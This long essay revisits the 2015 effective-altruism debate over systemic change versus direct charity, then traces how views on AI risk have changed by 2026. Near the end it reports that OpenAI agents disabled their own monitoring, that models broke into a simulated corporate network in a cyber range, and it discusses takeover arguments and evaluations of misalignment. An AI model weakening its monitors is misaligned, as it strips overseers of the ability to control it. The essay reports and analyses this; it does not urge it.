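An earlier 80,000 Hours post, *Systemic change becomes non-systemic change and vice versa*, offers a cleverer defence. It argues that almost everyone would rather treat the causes of poverty than the symptoms, and that if donors agree, they have probably left the symptoms short of money. But people's answers to a survey would be poor evidence of where they donate, and the millions given to Make-A-Wish suggest that many donors aren't thinking about the causes of problems at all.

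### What is a revolutionary worth?

Srinivasan raised the same objection in September and extended it. She accepted that effective altruism might in principle support an anti-capitalist revolution, and she knew that part of the movement was taking up immigration and farming reform. But she asked what the expected marginal value of becoming a revolutionary would be. To answer, one would have to assign a value and a probability to an "unrecognisably different world", and perhaps to people becoming different too. She thought effective altruists would in practice leave the world's institutions as they were.

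Benjamin Todd argued in his forum post on her review that if a changed system is worth V, and your effort has a probability P of bringing it about, then trying is worth V × P. By this reasoning, you should try if that exceeds the value of your next best option.

Suppose that a reform would save a million lives, and one person's career raises the chance of achieving it by one in 1,000. The career is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, well above the 580 that MacAskill's banker saves with bed nets. Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the reform goes wrong and causes a million deaths instead. V falls to 0.6 × 1,000,000 − 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 200,000, and the career is worth 200 lives, fewer than the banker saves. Under this rule, politics can be the better choice even when reform is unlikely to succeed, but only if we can be reasonably confident that the new system would be better. Todd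 thought most effective altruists held back because they weren't sure that V was large, and attempts to design new political and economic systems had a bad record.

That explains their reluctance about revolution, but it applies much less well to ordinary reforms. Gabriel cites estimates that trade barriers cost people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year, and illicit financial flows another $25 billion. A $10 million campaign with a one-in-1,000 chance of removing those barriers for ten years would have an expected benefit of $100 billion × 10 × 0.001 = $1 billion, or $100 for each dollar spent. A dollar given to GiveDirectly delivers less than a dollar to a recipient. Even at odds of one in 100,000, the campaign would roughly match GiveDirectly. These odds are invented, and not all of the gain would reach poor families. Still, most economists are confident that freer trade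 would help these countries, so doubts about V can't be the reason for ignoring trade reform.

Todd wrote that another reading of Srinivasan, if true, was the most worrying possibility for the movement. On this reading, a reform might look worthless to each person who considers it alone but be the best option for all of them together. Suppose a reform would save 10 million lives but needs 1,000 campaigners to win. Each campaigner who expects the others to stay at home calculates that joining would save nobody, but if all 1,000 join, they save 10,000 lives each. In the comments, Todd at first couldn't think of much he would do differently because of the review, then took that back and said coordination needed more thought.

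One commenter thought Srinivasan wanted effective altruists to learn how power works from socialist, feminist and anti-racist scholars before they calculated anything. Another thought it was hopeless to argue with people who would be put off by the expression V × P. The second commenter also warned against even studying revolution, because the movement might look communist to those with "the funds and influence that we actually need". This warning illustrated Srinivasan's earlier claim that effective altruism tries to understand power only "to better align itself with it".

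### "Beware Systemic Change"

Scott Alexander was one of the few who replied by defending the neglect of politics. In *Beware Systemic Change*, on Slate Star Codex, he used the distinction from school English lessons between man against nature and man against man. Curing disease is man against nature, because everyone wants the sick to get better and only a lack of resources stops it. Raising the minimum wage is man against man, because its opponents disagree with it and aren't just short of money or information.

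Much of the post is a dialogue between Alice, who favours politics, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob says that if some altruists give $10 million to the Democrats and others give $10 million to the Republicans, the donations cancel out and $20 million that could have healed the sick is gone. Alice answers that effective altruists would mostly end up on the same side. Bob replies that they would then need to be right, and he compares picking the right side in politics with picking stocks, where everyone else is trying too and thinking hard doesn't make you rich.

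The comparison between markets and politics is weaker than Bob admits. Traders who know better than the market make money, and their trades make the price more accurate. Voters gain nothing from knowing better than the electorate and lose almost nothing by being wrong, so there is less reason to expect that the good political ideas have already been used.

Bob's best examples are historical. In the 1920s, he says, nearly all educated, scientifically minded people admired the Soviet Union. Friedrich Engels earned to give, taking a job he disliked in his family's Manchester firm to support Karl Marx. He thereby picked out and funded the most influential thinker of the age. Bob thinks this led to mass murder that outweighs all the good hundreds of modest donors could do. Wiblin had used the same example in July, and also guessed that Engels did more harm than good.

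The example of Engels shows how much harm political reform can do, but a fair test would also have to include reformers who succeeded, such as the abolitionists and the civil rights movement, which Gabriel mentions. If one Engels can undo the work of hundreds of careful donors, one good abolitionist can do more good than all of them. Nobody in the dialogue compares the total harm reformers have done with the total good. Bob says there are many more ways to break a system than to improve it, but that doesn't settle the matter, because reformers don't choose their reforms at random.

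In the second half of the post, Alexander worried that political arguments would drive people out of the movement. Only 7 per cent of Americans fully supported open borders, he wrote, and newcomers who found effective altruists mocking the other 93 per cent would leave. People had threatened to quit after a recent meeting served meat as well as the vegetarian food it had advertised, so he didn't expect the movement to survive arguments about capitalism. He argued that if everyone took up systemic change "we would probably have a civil war", whereas if everyone gave 10 per cent to effective charities, the money would more than end world poverty.

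Alexander later added a note at the top of the post saying that, after reading the comments, he was no longer sure he agreed with the first half, which includes Bob's case against taking sides. He still thought the second half was right, though not a knock-down argument, and said other considerations might outweigh it. The first commenter had suggested that Alexander really meant people should beware of *campaigning* for systemic change, since he had said little against the change itself.

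### Long odds on AI, but not on politics?

By 2015 many effective altruists were willing to bet on AI safety research, although no trials supported it and there was no reliable way to learn whether it was working. That December, Wiblin put the odds for a single researcher at about one in 17,000. People who accept that bet can't reject a political campaign just because it will probably fail or because nobody can run an experiment on it. Todd used the same comparison to defend the movement. He said its interest in existential risk proved it wasn't afraid of long odds, so that fear couldn't be why it avoided revolution.

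The usual reason for treating AI differently was that so few people worked on it. Alexander pointed out that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, spent $100 million a year, and that the smaller Cato Institute's $30 million was probably more than all AI risk and effective animal rights charities had combined. One more person ought to make more difference in a field of about 25 people than in Washington. This is a fair argument against joining Brookings, but a weaker one against working on causes such as illicit financial flows, which few voters have heard of.

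Alexander also thought AI risk was more like curing disease than like politics, because people who find it silly are still happy to let others work on it. That was true of proving theorems, but trying to regulate or delay AI would have set altruists against some very rich companies.

The danger of doing harm doesn't separate the two causes either. Bob's Engels can fairly be described as a donor who funded a brilliant thinker, spread his ideas among powerful people and ended up hastening the disaster. Matthews feared the same might happen with AI. Politics has a long record of such failures, while AI safety in 2015 was too young to have a record of any kind. Warnings of an AI catastrophe might also put off recruits, just as support for open borders might. Alexander advised keeping fairly quiet about AI in public, but he did not suggest the same for politics.

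The movement's one decent reason for preferring AI to politics was that AI was less crowded, and that reason depends on an assumption that a philosopher later questioned. Its other reasons applied about equally to both causes.

### The philosophers' sequel

When academics took up the debate, Berkey gave Singer's defence its most careful form. He reduced effective altruism to four commitments: well-off people have very strong moral reasons to put significant resources into important problems; those reasons include improving everyone's welfare impartially; people should prefer the efforts that do this most efficiently; and they should use the best empirical methods to find them. Berkey argued that no version of the institutional critique is both plausible and inconsistent with these commitments. In his view, they already favour reform if it would do more good, and if it would do less, the critics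 must explain why people should choose it while others go without help. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he used the same comparison as McMahan, to a doctor who treats the war wounded.

This argument works against anyone who holds that reform matters more than the people it is meant to help, but most of the critics in 2015 didn't hold that. Deaton wanted students to go to Washington because he thought it would save more African children. Berkey accepted that his four commitments might support putting reform first, which doesn't answer Kuhn's question.

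Alexander Dietz tried to find a fault in the principle itself, and made Todd's worry about coordination more precise. In Dietz's example two people, whom Antonin Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, calls Alice and Bob, must each choose option A or B. The numbers show how much good results:

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| Alice chooses B | 0 | 1 |

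Suppose two people each choose between option A, which could be a political campaign, and option B, which could be the usual charities. They do 2 units of good if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If both choose B, each has done the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they have done half of what they could have. Dietz concluded that effective altruists need obligations as a group, not only as individuals.

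Todd had described the problem as similar to a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game the players want different things, and each gains by betraying the other. Alice and Bob want the same thing, so they can solve their problem by talking. Broi made more or less this argument, saying that contacting other people is itself something an individual can do to increase the good she does, and that effective altruists contact each other constantly. He also doubted Dietz's real example, Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Nobody knew in advance that a hundred donors would swing the election and one would do nothing. Each donor would reasonably expect to raise Clinton's chances a little, so the calculation looked much the same for one person as for many.

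Broi then offered a better objection, aimed at how effective altruists choose causes. They usually look for neglected problems because they assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar or worker achieves less than the one before. Bed nets fit this assumption, because the first nets go where malaria is worst. But Broi, in his *Summary of my academic paper "Effective Altruism and Systemic Change"*, argues that systemic change often has increasing returns once fairly large resources go into it. Suppose a campaign has a 1 per cent chance of success with 100 workers, 4 per cent with 200 and 20 per cent with 400. Each of the second hundred workers adds 0.03 percentage points, and each of the next two hundred adds 0.08. People who avoid crowded causes would therefore pass over the campaign just as each extra worker began to add more to its chance of success.

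Nobody has shown that most campaigns behave like this. Some would fail at any size, and a winning campaign must eventually reach a point where more workers add little. But effective altruists can't just assume the opposite, and their preference for AI depended heavily on that assumption.

Gabriel found a related problem in the movement's willingness to change causes when the evidence changes. Effective altruists are proud of this, and Karnofsky's change of mind about AI is a good example. The abolitionists, by contrast, stuck to one aim for decades, which gave them time to become experts, win admirers for their integrity, survive bad years and notice when an opportunity came. A movement that re-ranks its causes every year might drop a campaign just before it succeeds. Gabriel recommended that effective altruists form alliances with committed campaign groups rather than all become campaigners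 themselves.

His paper also observes that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would very likely make up the difference if small donors stopped giving to GiveWell's top charities. A small donor's gift for bed nets would then buy no extra nets, but would leave the foundation with more to spend on something else, which in 2015 could have been immigration reform, prisons or AI. A donor who chose nets because she distrusted politics might therefore have been funding political work.

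Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied in *Effective altruism: an elucidation and a defence* that the movement was much broader in its ethics, causes and methods than Gabriel's account of it. He had treated it as roughly utilitarianism applied to global health, with randomised trials as its evidence. But he had distinguished the "thick" version he was criticising from a "thin" one compatible with many moral theories, and admitted that not every member held every part of the thick version. The growth of AI work supports Halstead and his colleagues, since that work was not based on trials. But people who can fund AI research on the strength of an argument can fund political reform in the same way, so they cannot use a lack of trials as an excuse for not doing so.

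Timothy Syme took the objection furthest in his article "Charity vs Revolution". He introduced it to effective altruists in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection*, calling it a more charitable restatement of the objection than people often see. He argues that taking systemic change seriously means making controversial judgements about how societies work, which no experiment can confirm, and that charity may not be worth doing at all, even for someone who cares only about helping others. He also argues that people sustain or undermine harmful practices through ordinary economic decisions, so resisting those practices could be as effective and as demanding as giving. That could be true, but anyone who persuades a donor to stop buying bed nets for the sake of a social theory takes a large risk with other people's children, which the word "controversial" understates.

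Defenders of effective altruism tend to reply that the critics have no better plan. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) quotes Richard Pettigrew's complaint that critics too often find fault "without offering a workable alternative". The post argues that critics would owe nobody an alternative if the movement did more harm than good. It accepts for the sake of argument that GiveWell does good, but doubts that the movement as a whole does. In 2015, at least, the critics did have alternatives. Deaton named tariffs, arms sales and drug patents, Acemoglu named Amnesty, and Rubenstein proposed a database. Neither side had worked out what a dollar spent on any of them would achieve.

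## How have the 2015 claims, and the views of those who made them, held up?

In August 2022, seven years after the conference at Google, Dylan Matthews was still uneasy about effective altruism. In a history of the movement for Vox, excerpted by REDEF (2022), he wrote that it had become richer, weirder and more politically powerful in five years. He thought these changes could "massively expand or massively undermine" the good it did. Much of the new money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the best-known person to take up earning to give, and Matthews worried that the movement depended too heavily on a few donors like him. That November Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

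Matthews was right to worry about the donors. He now thinks he was wrong about AI.

### Matthews on his mistake

Matthews joined Coefficient Giving, formerly the Open Philanthropy Project, in December 2025. His staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews*, lists him under abundance and growth, not AI. The following April Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. (He added that later conferences were no longer on the record for journalists, because of what he had done.)

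Matthews blames two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI were a serious danger, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Karnofsky had made a similar assumption about the experts until he met them. Matthews also saw himself as a "grumpy empiricist". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outwit people required too much imagination.

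He now gives much more credit to the people who predicted it. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast in 2024 that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Many people thought Aschenbrenner's forecasts were wild. By April, companies were on course to spend $650 billion to $700 billion.

Matthews recalls coming across worries about AI while writing a profile of Open Philanthropy. He doesn't mention his 2014 interview with Bostrom, which shows that he understood the argument but didn't believe it. That suggests the second habit was the main problem.

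His evidence is also a little selective. He remembers talking at Google to Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of its AI, Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Their careers make betting on AI look wise. But people who later became important are easier to remember, and his account is unlikely to include anyone at the conference who spent the next ten years on research that led nowhere.

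Someone can also be right about how fast AI would improve but wrong about whether it will kill us. Matthews says his error was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not disagreeing with any particular estimate of the danger. He still doubts that the economy will soon grow by 30 per cent a year. He does not return to his objections about the wizard, meta-charity or the movement's narrow membership, so he hasn't withdrawn them.

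### Singer, for and against

Peter Singer's views have changed less, though not in a single direction. In a 2015 interview, he told Matthews that he could see how people might find and deflect an asteroid, but not how anyone could make an AI takeover less likely. A year later he suggested that AI researchers had an incentive to play up the importance of their field, which is close to what Matthews had said about computer scientists. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?* collects this and other remarks, including one from 2019 that gave the article its title. Singer thought too much money was going into such work, and that a movement worried about AI taking over would be "a very narrow movement".

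The article's author uses Singer's own standard against him. Singer had said that if the risk of extinction were 1 per cent, reducing it would definitely be worthwhile, and a survey of AI experts had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent. But Singer's main objection had always been that nobody knew how to reduce the risk, and a higher estimate of the risk doesn't answer that. The author has a better reply to this objection, which is that if nobody knows how to make AI safe, that is a reason to pay for research. This supports paying for some research, but Singer had no quarrel with individual donors who wanted to do that, and objected to funding it on a large scale.

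In October 2021 Singer wrote "The Hinge of History", which Common Dreams (2021) republished. Karnofsky had argued that people alive today might help decide whether life spreads through the galaxy. Singer granted that this could be true, but feared that a goal as large as filling the galaxy could excuse almost anything, just as Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify terror that Marx never imagined. In 2015 Scott Alexander had used Marx and Engels to warn effective altruists against political reform. The example seems to count against any movement whose aims are big enough, which limits its use in choosing between them.

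Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now. He thought that getting people out of poverty and into school was "as likely to move things in the right direction as almost anything else". The Centre for Effective Altruism had told Matthews something similar. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to help poor families were also among the best ways to stop AI from killing everyone, and Singer gave no reason to expect it. He added, more convincingly, that this work would have been worth doing even if we turn out not to be living at a hinge of history.

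By 2024 Singer was willing to spend far more on extinction risks. In *Will humans survive the next 100 years?* (Singer, 2024), he discussed Toby Ord's proposal to spend 1 per cent of the world's GDP on reducing them, and wrote that "it would be hard to argue that it is too much". One per cent is roughly $1 trillion a year, a thousand times what Ord thought governments were spending in 2020. The proposal covers all extinction risks, including those that governments understand much better than AI.

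Singer kept his doubts about what the movement should emphasise. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, now titled after its first question, *What are the most critical mistakes the animal advocacy movement risks making*, a reader asked him what effective altruism gets most wrong. He named its emphasis on longtermism. He isn't against longtermism, but thinks the emphasis puts off people who would otherwise learn that some ways of doing good are hundreds of times better than others. Another reader asked whether there was a principled point at which to stop following expected value to ever stranger conclusions. Singer said he had no good answer, and that his own was "more pragmatic than principled". Alexander had said much the same in 2015 about his "sanity-preserving exception".

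Singer also told the forum that he would like more effective altruists to engage with the objection that charity is a Band-Aid, and to look for feasible structural changes. In 2015 he had told *Boston Review* that the Band-Aids were not bad. He still recommends such charity, but his view is now somewhat closer to Acemoglu's and Deaton's.

### MacAskill and the academics

Srinivasan had to look outside William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for material on AI. MacAskill has since said, in a conversation that Singer published, that he had become more and more concerned about AI and thought it more likely than not that it would bring enormous changes within five or ten years. He worries that people could lose control of AI systems, but worries most about "intense concentration of power", because a ruler whose machines can do everyone's job no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Ryan Carey made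 nearly the same argument to Matthews in 2015.

MacAskill still gives away everything he earns above the equivalent of £20,000, and still compares charities by the cost of saving a life. He now puts that cost at $5,000, up from $3,400.

Some people in the movement think effective altruism should leave AI to the specialists and fade away, while others want it to go back to health and animals. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a post based on a memo for a leaders' meeting, argues that effective altruists should instead help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It proposes that they take up neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, their character and their power to persuade.

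Two of the movement's academic critics have also turned to AI, though not to extinction risk. Iason Gabriel, who had accused effective altruists of neglecting the worst off, went to work on the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind. Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. His estimate predates the systems of 2025 and 2026, and the ten years are far from over.

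### What later critics kept, and what they added

Much of the later criticism resembled what Vox had published in 2015. In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile Torres called the concern with extinction a "secular religion" that serves the preferences of elites. Matthews had already attributed this concern to effective altruists' class interests. Torres's article began with Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors Srinivasan had named, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was runaway warming. Torres added that belief in an astronomically valuable future could justify harming people now, and Singer credited Torres with this point in "The Hinge of History".

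Critics also repeated, more harshly, the complaint that the movement had turned from helping the poor to AI. Matthews had described a drift, but by 2024 Techdirt had published an article titled *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*.

Bankman-Fried's fraud revived an objection from *Boston Review*, where Acemoglu had compared charities to vigilantes who answer to nobody. Wenar (2024), a long essay in *Wired* by the philosopher Leif Wenar, also raised accountability. He wrote that Bankman-Fried was at last facing it, while the movement's founders had "always struggled to escape" it. But the harm Acemoglu described was a slow loss of trust in a state, which is different from a crime with identifiable victims. It also isn't clear that the founders' ideas led to the fraud. Years earlier, MacAskill had stopped recommending jobs that he thought did direct harm, and he had never recommended embezzling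 from customers.

Other critics have become more moderate about AI itself since 2015, when the usual complaint was that the danger was imaginary. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group concerned with automated decisions. They say they take both long-term and present risks seriously, but object to "extreme positions" about superintelligence because these get in the way of governing AI.

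The biggest change is that some critics now accuse effective altruists of not fearing AI enough. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, accuses utilitarians at those companies of dreaming of a universe full of blissful machines and being willing to risk human extinction to get it. A commenter under Carey's reply to Matthews had raised this idea in 2015, but it was only a hypothetical puzzle then because no one reading could have replaced humanity.

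These attacks centre on Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars, which Torres thinks should worry everyone. In 2015 Srinivasan complained that the movement's donors came from the technology industry, whereas the complaint now is that its members own part of that industry.

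### The four doubts about AI

In 2015 Matthews doubted that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence would give a computer power, that the computer would act as an agent, and that anyone knew what a "friendly" machine would be. Events since then have weakened the first three doubts.

In one of Bostrom's cartoon examples, a machine turned the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). AI has passed nearly everybody in mathematics, well before the dates in the surveys that Carey cited. It can still fail at things people find easy, so people can dispute the term "human-level", but machines can clearly do intellectual work of the highest kind.

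Whether intelligence brings power is harder to test. Carey expected computer security to be one source of that power. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did it at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Breaking into a company's network is also far from ruling the world, but it is one answer to Matthews's question of how a mind confined to a computer could do anything to anyone.

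The hope that advanced AI would stay a tool has fared worst. Companies built agents because customers wanted AI to do work as well as answer questions. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), described two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even if it was only persistence, the agents removed an obstacle to their task, which is the first step in Bostrom's argument. That wouldn't be enough to show that his conclusion is right.

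Matthews's fourth doubt looks as strong as it did in 2015. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because of how Anthropic had trained them. Askell and her colleagues have described at length what they want Claude to be like, but nobody can yet confirm that a much more capable model would turn out that way.

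### Who worries now

Matthews and Srinivasan treated fear of AI as something that technology people had talked themselves into. That fear is now common among Americans. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports the same result from all five surveys it compares. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

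The polls count against Singer's prediction that worrying about AI would keep a movement narrow. If effective altruism is still unpopular, its ties to the companies that people are worried about may be a better explanation. But the polls can't show that the danger from AI is real, and people who tell a pollster they are concerned may not think about it again that week. The polls also don't show that Matthews was wrong about how the belief arose in 2015. Some of the 73 per cent presumably got the idea indirectly from the same small group. Others may have got it from films, as a sceptic suggested in the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, which Matthews had reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

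The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman also announced, just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up an institute to bring in other mathematicians. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he agreed to advise it, though he had always worried more about climate change and was not sure how much to fear AI. His case for the institute does not depend on counting future generations. He reasoned that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

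This is the argument Wiblin made in 2015, now from a much more distinguished author, and it has the same weakness. It depends on the 0.1 figure, which nobody knows how to check. If 1,000 mathematicians could together achieve it, each would save over 8,000 lives in expectation. If the true figure is 0.0001, each would save about eight, which a donor could match by spending $40,000 on bed nets.

Tsimerman's motives are also hard to classify. He sacrificed the work that won him the highest prize in his subject, but he told people he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. That gave him a reason to look for another use for his skills, and he found one that needs mathematicians. In 2015 a commenter suggested that computer scientists might be right about the problem and biased about the solution. Tsimerman partly agrees, at least about his own field. According to Gowers, he readily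 admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than better theory.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, quoted at length in nescio13's *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026), has taken this further. He points out that we protect ourselves from fire with building materials, inspectors and fire codes rather than by making safe matches. These protections are slow and expensive, and no match company would pay for them. He asks readers to imagine that the atomic bomb, the hole in the ozone layer, acid rain and the rest of the twentieth century's technological problems had all arrived in 1901, with as many new ones in 1902. He argues that institutions could not keep up even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. When he says this to people who work on technical AI safety, they usually agree that somebody should also work on policy. In November 2026 he took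 his popular textbook on neural networks offline because he no longer wanted to help train people to build them.

### Did the early work help?

In his 2026 article, Matthews doesn't mention his old fear that safety research might bring the catastrophe closer. That is a pity, because that fear has held up better than anything else he wrote about AI.

The blogger henryaj gives the main examples in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned programs that continued a text plausibly into assistants that people would pay for. The method worked, and it was much in the spirit of Stuart Russell's plans for teaching machines what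 people want, which Carey had cited in 2015 to defend safety research.

Effective altruists were also among the first to work out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. At OpenAI, Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer on a single model, while colleagues argued for smaller steps. He later left to start Anthropic. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, four months after his warning on the panel at Google.

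The blogger admits that all this might have happened anyway. Amodei's defenders can make the same argument, but it also takes away much of the safety movement's credit for good work. The sceptic on the forum argued that companies would have studied how their models work without encouragement, because customers don't want a black box. If companies would have invented everything useful on their own, then the movement neither sped up the race nor made it safer, and its money would have done more good spent on bed nets. Anyone who credits the movement with the benefits but not the acceleration needs to explain why only the benefits depended on it.

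Others on the forum listed government institutes for AI safety, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes, and Redwood Research's work on controlling models that may not be trustworthy. They thought effective altruists had made at least some of this happen sooner. Another commenter complained that the list didn't answer the sceptic, who had asked whether such things made anyone safer. The reply was that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

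That reply is fair, but it means we have learned almost nothing from the past eleven years about whether the 2015 donations were worthwhile. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by now was 1 per cent without the donations and 0.99 per cent if they worked. The chance of getting this far without a catastrophe was then 99.01 per cent if they worked and 99 per cent if they didn't. Someone who began with even odds that the donations worked should now put the probability at 50.003 per cent. A catastrophe tomorrow would hardly settle the question either, since the donations might have delayed or hastened it.

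The early interest in AI has also led to large charitable pledges. According to a commenter on the forum, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which came to about $37.8 billion in the spring of 2026. Many early employees have also made pledges, and the commenter expects a good part of the money to go to causes other than AI. After the company's listing in the autumn, MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* to expect "a huge unlock of charitable money". The blogger nescio13, who quotes the interview, wonders whether this is a small gain in the midst of a much larger disaster.

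If a tenth of the founders' money bought bed nets at $5,000 a life, it would save roughly 756,000 people, or somewhat fewer as the cheapest opportunities ran out. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so if founding Anthropic raised the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 11,000, the nets would not make up for it, even if we ignore everyone who might be born later. If founding Anthropic lowered the chance by that much, the nets would save about as many lives again.
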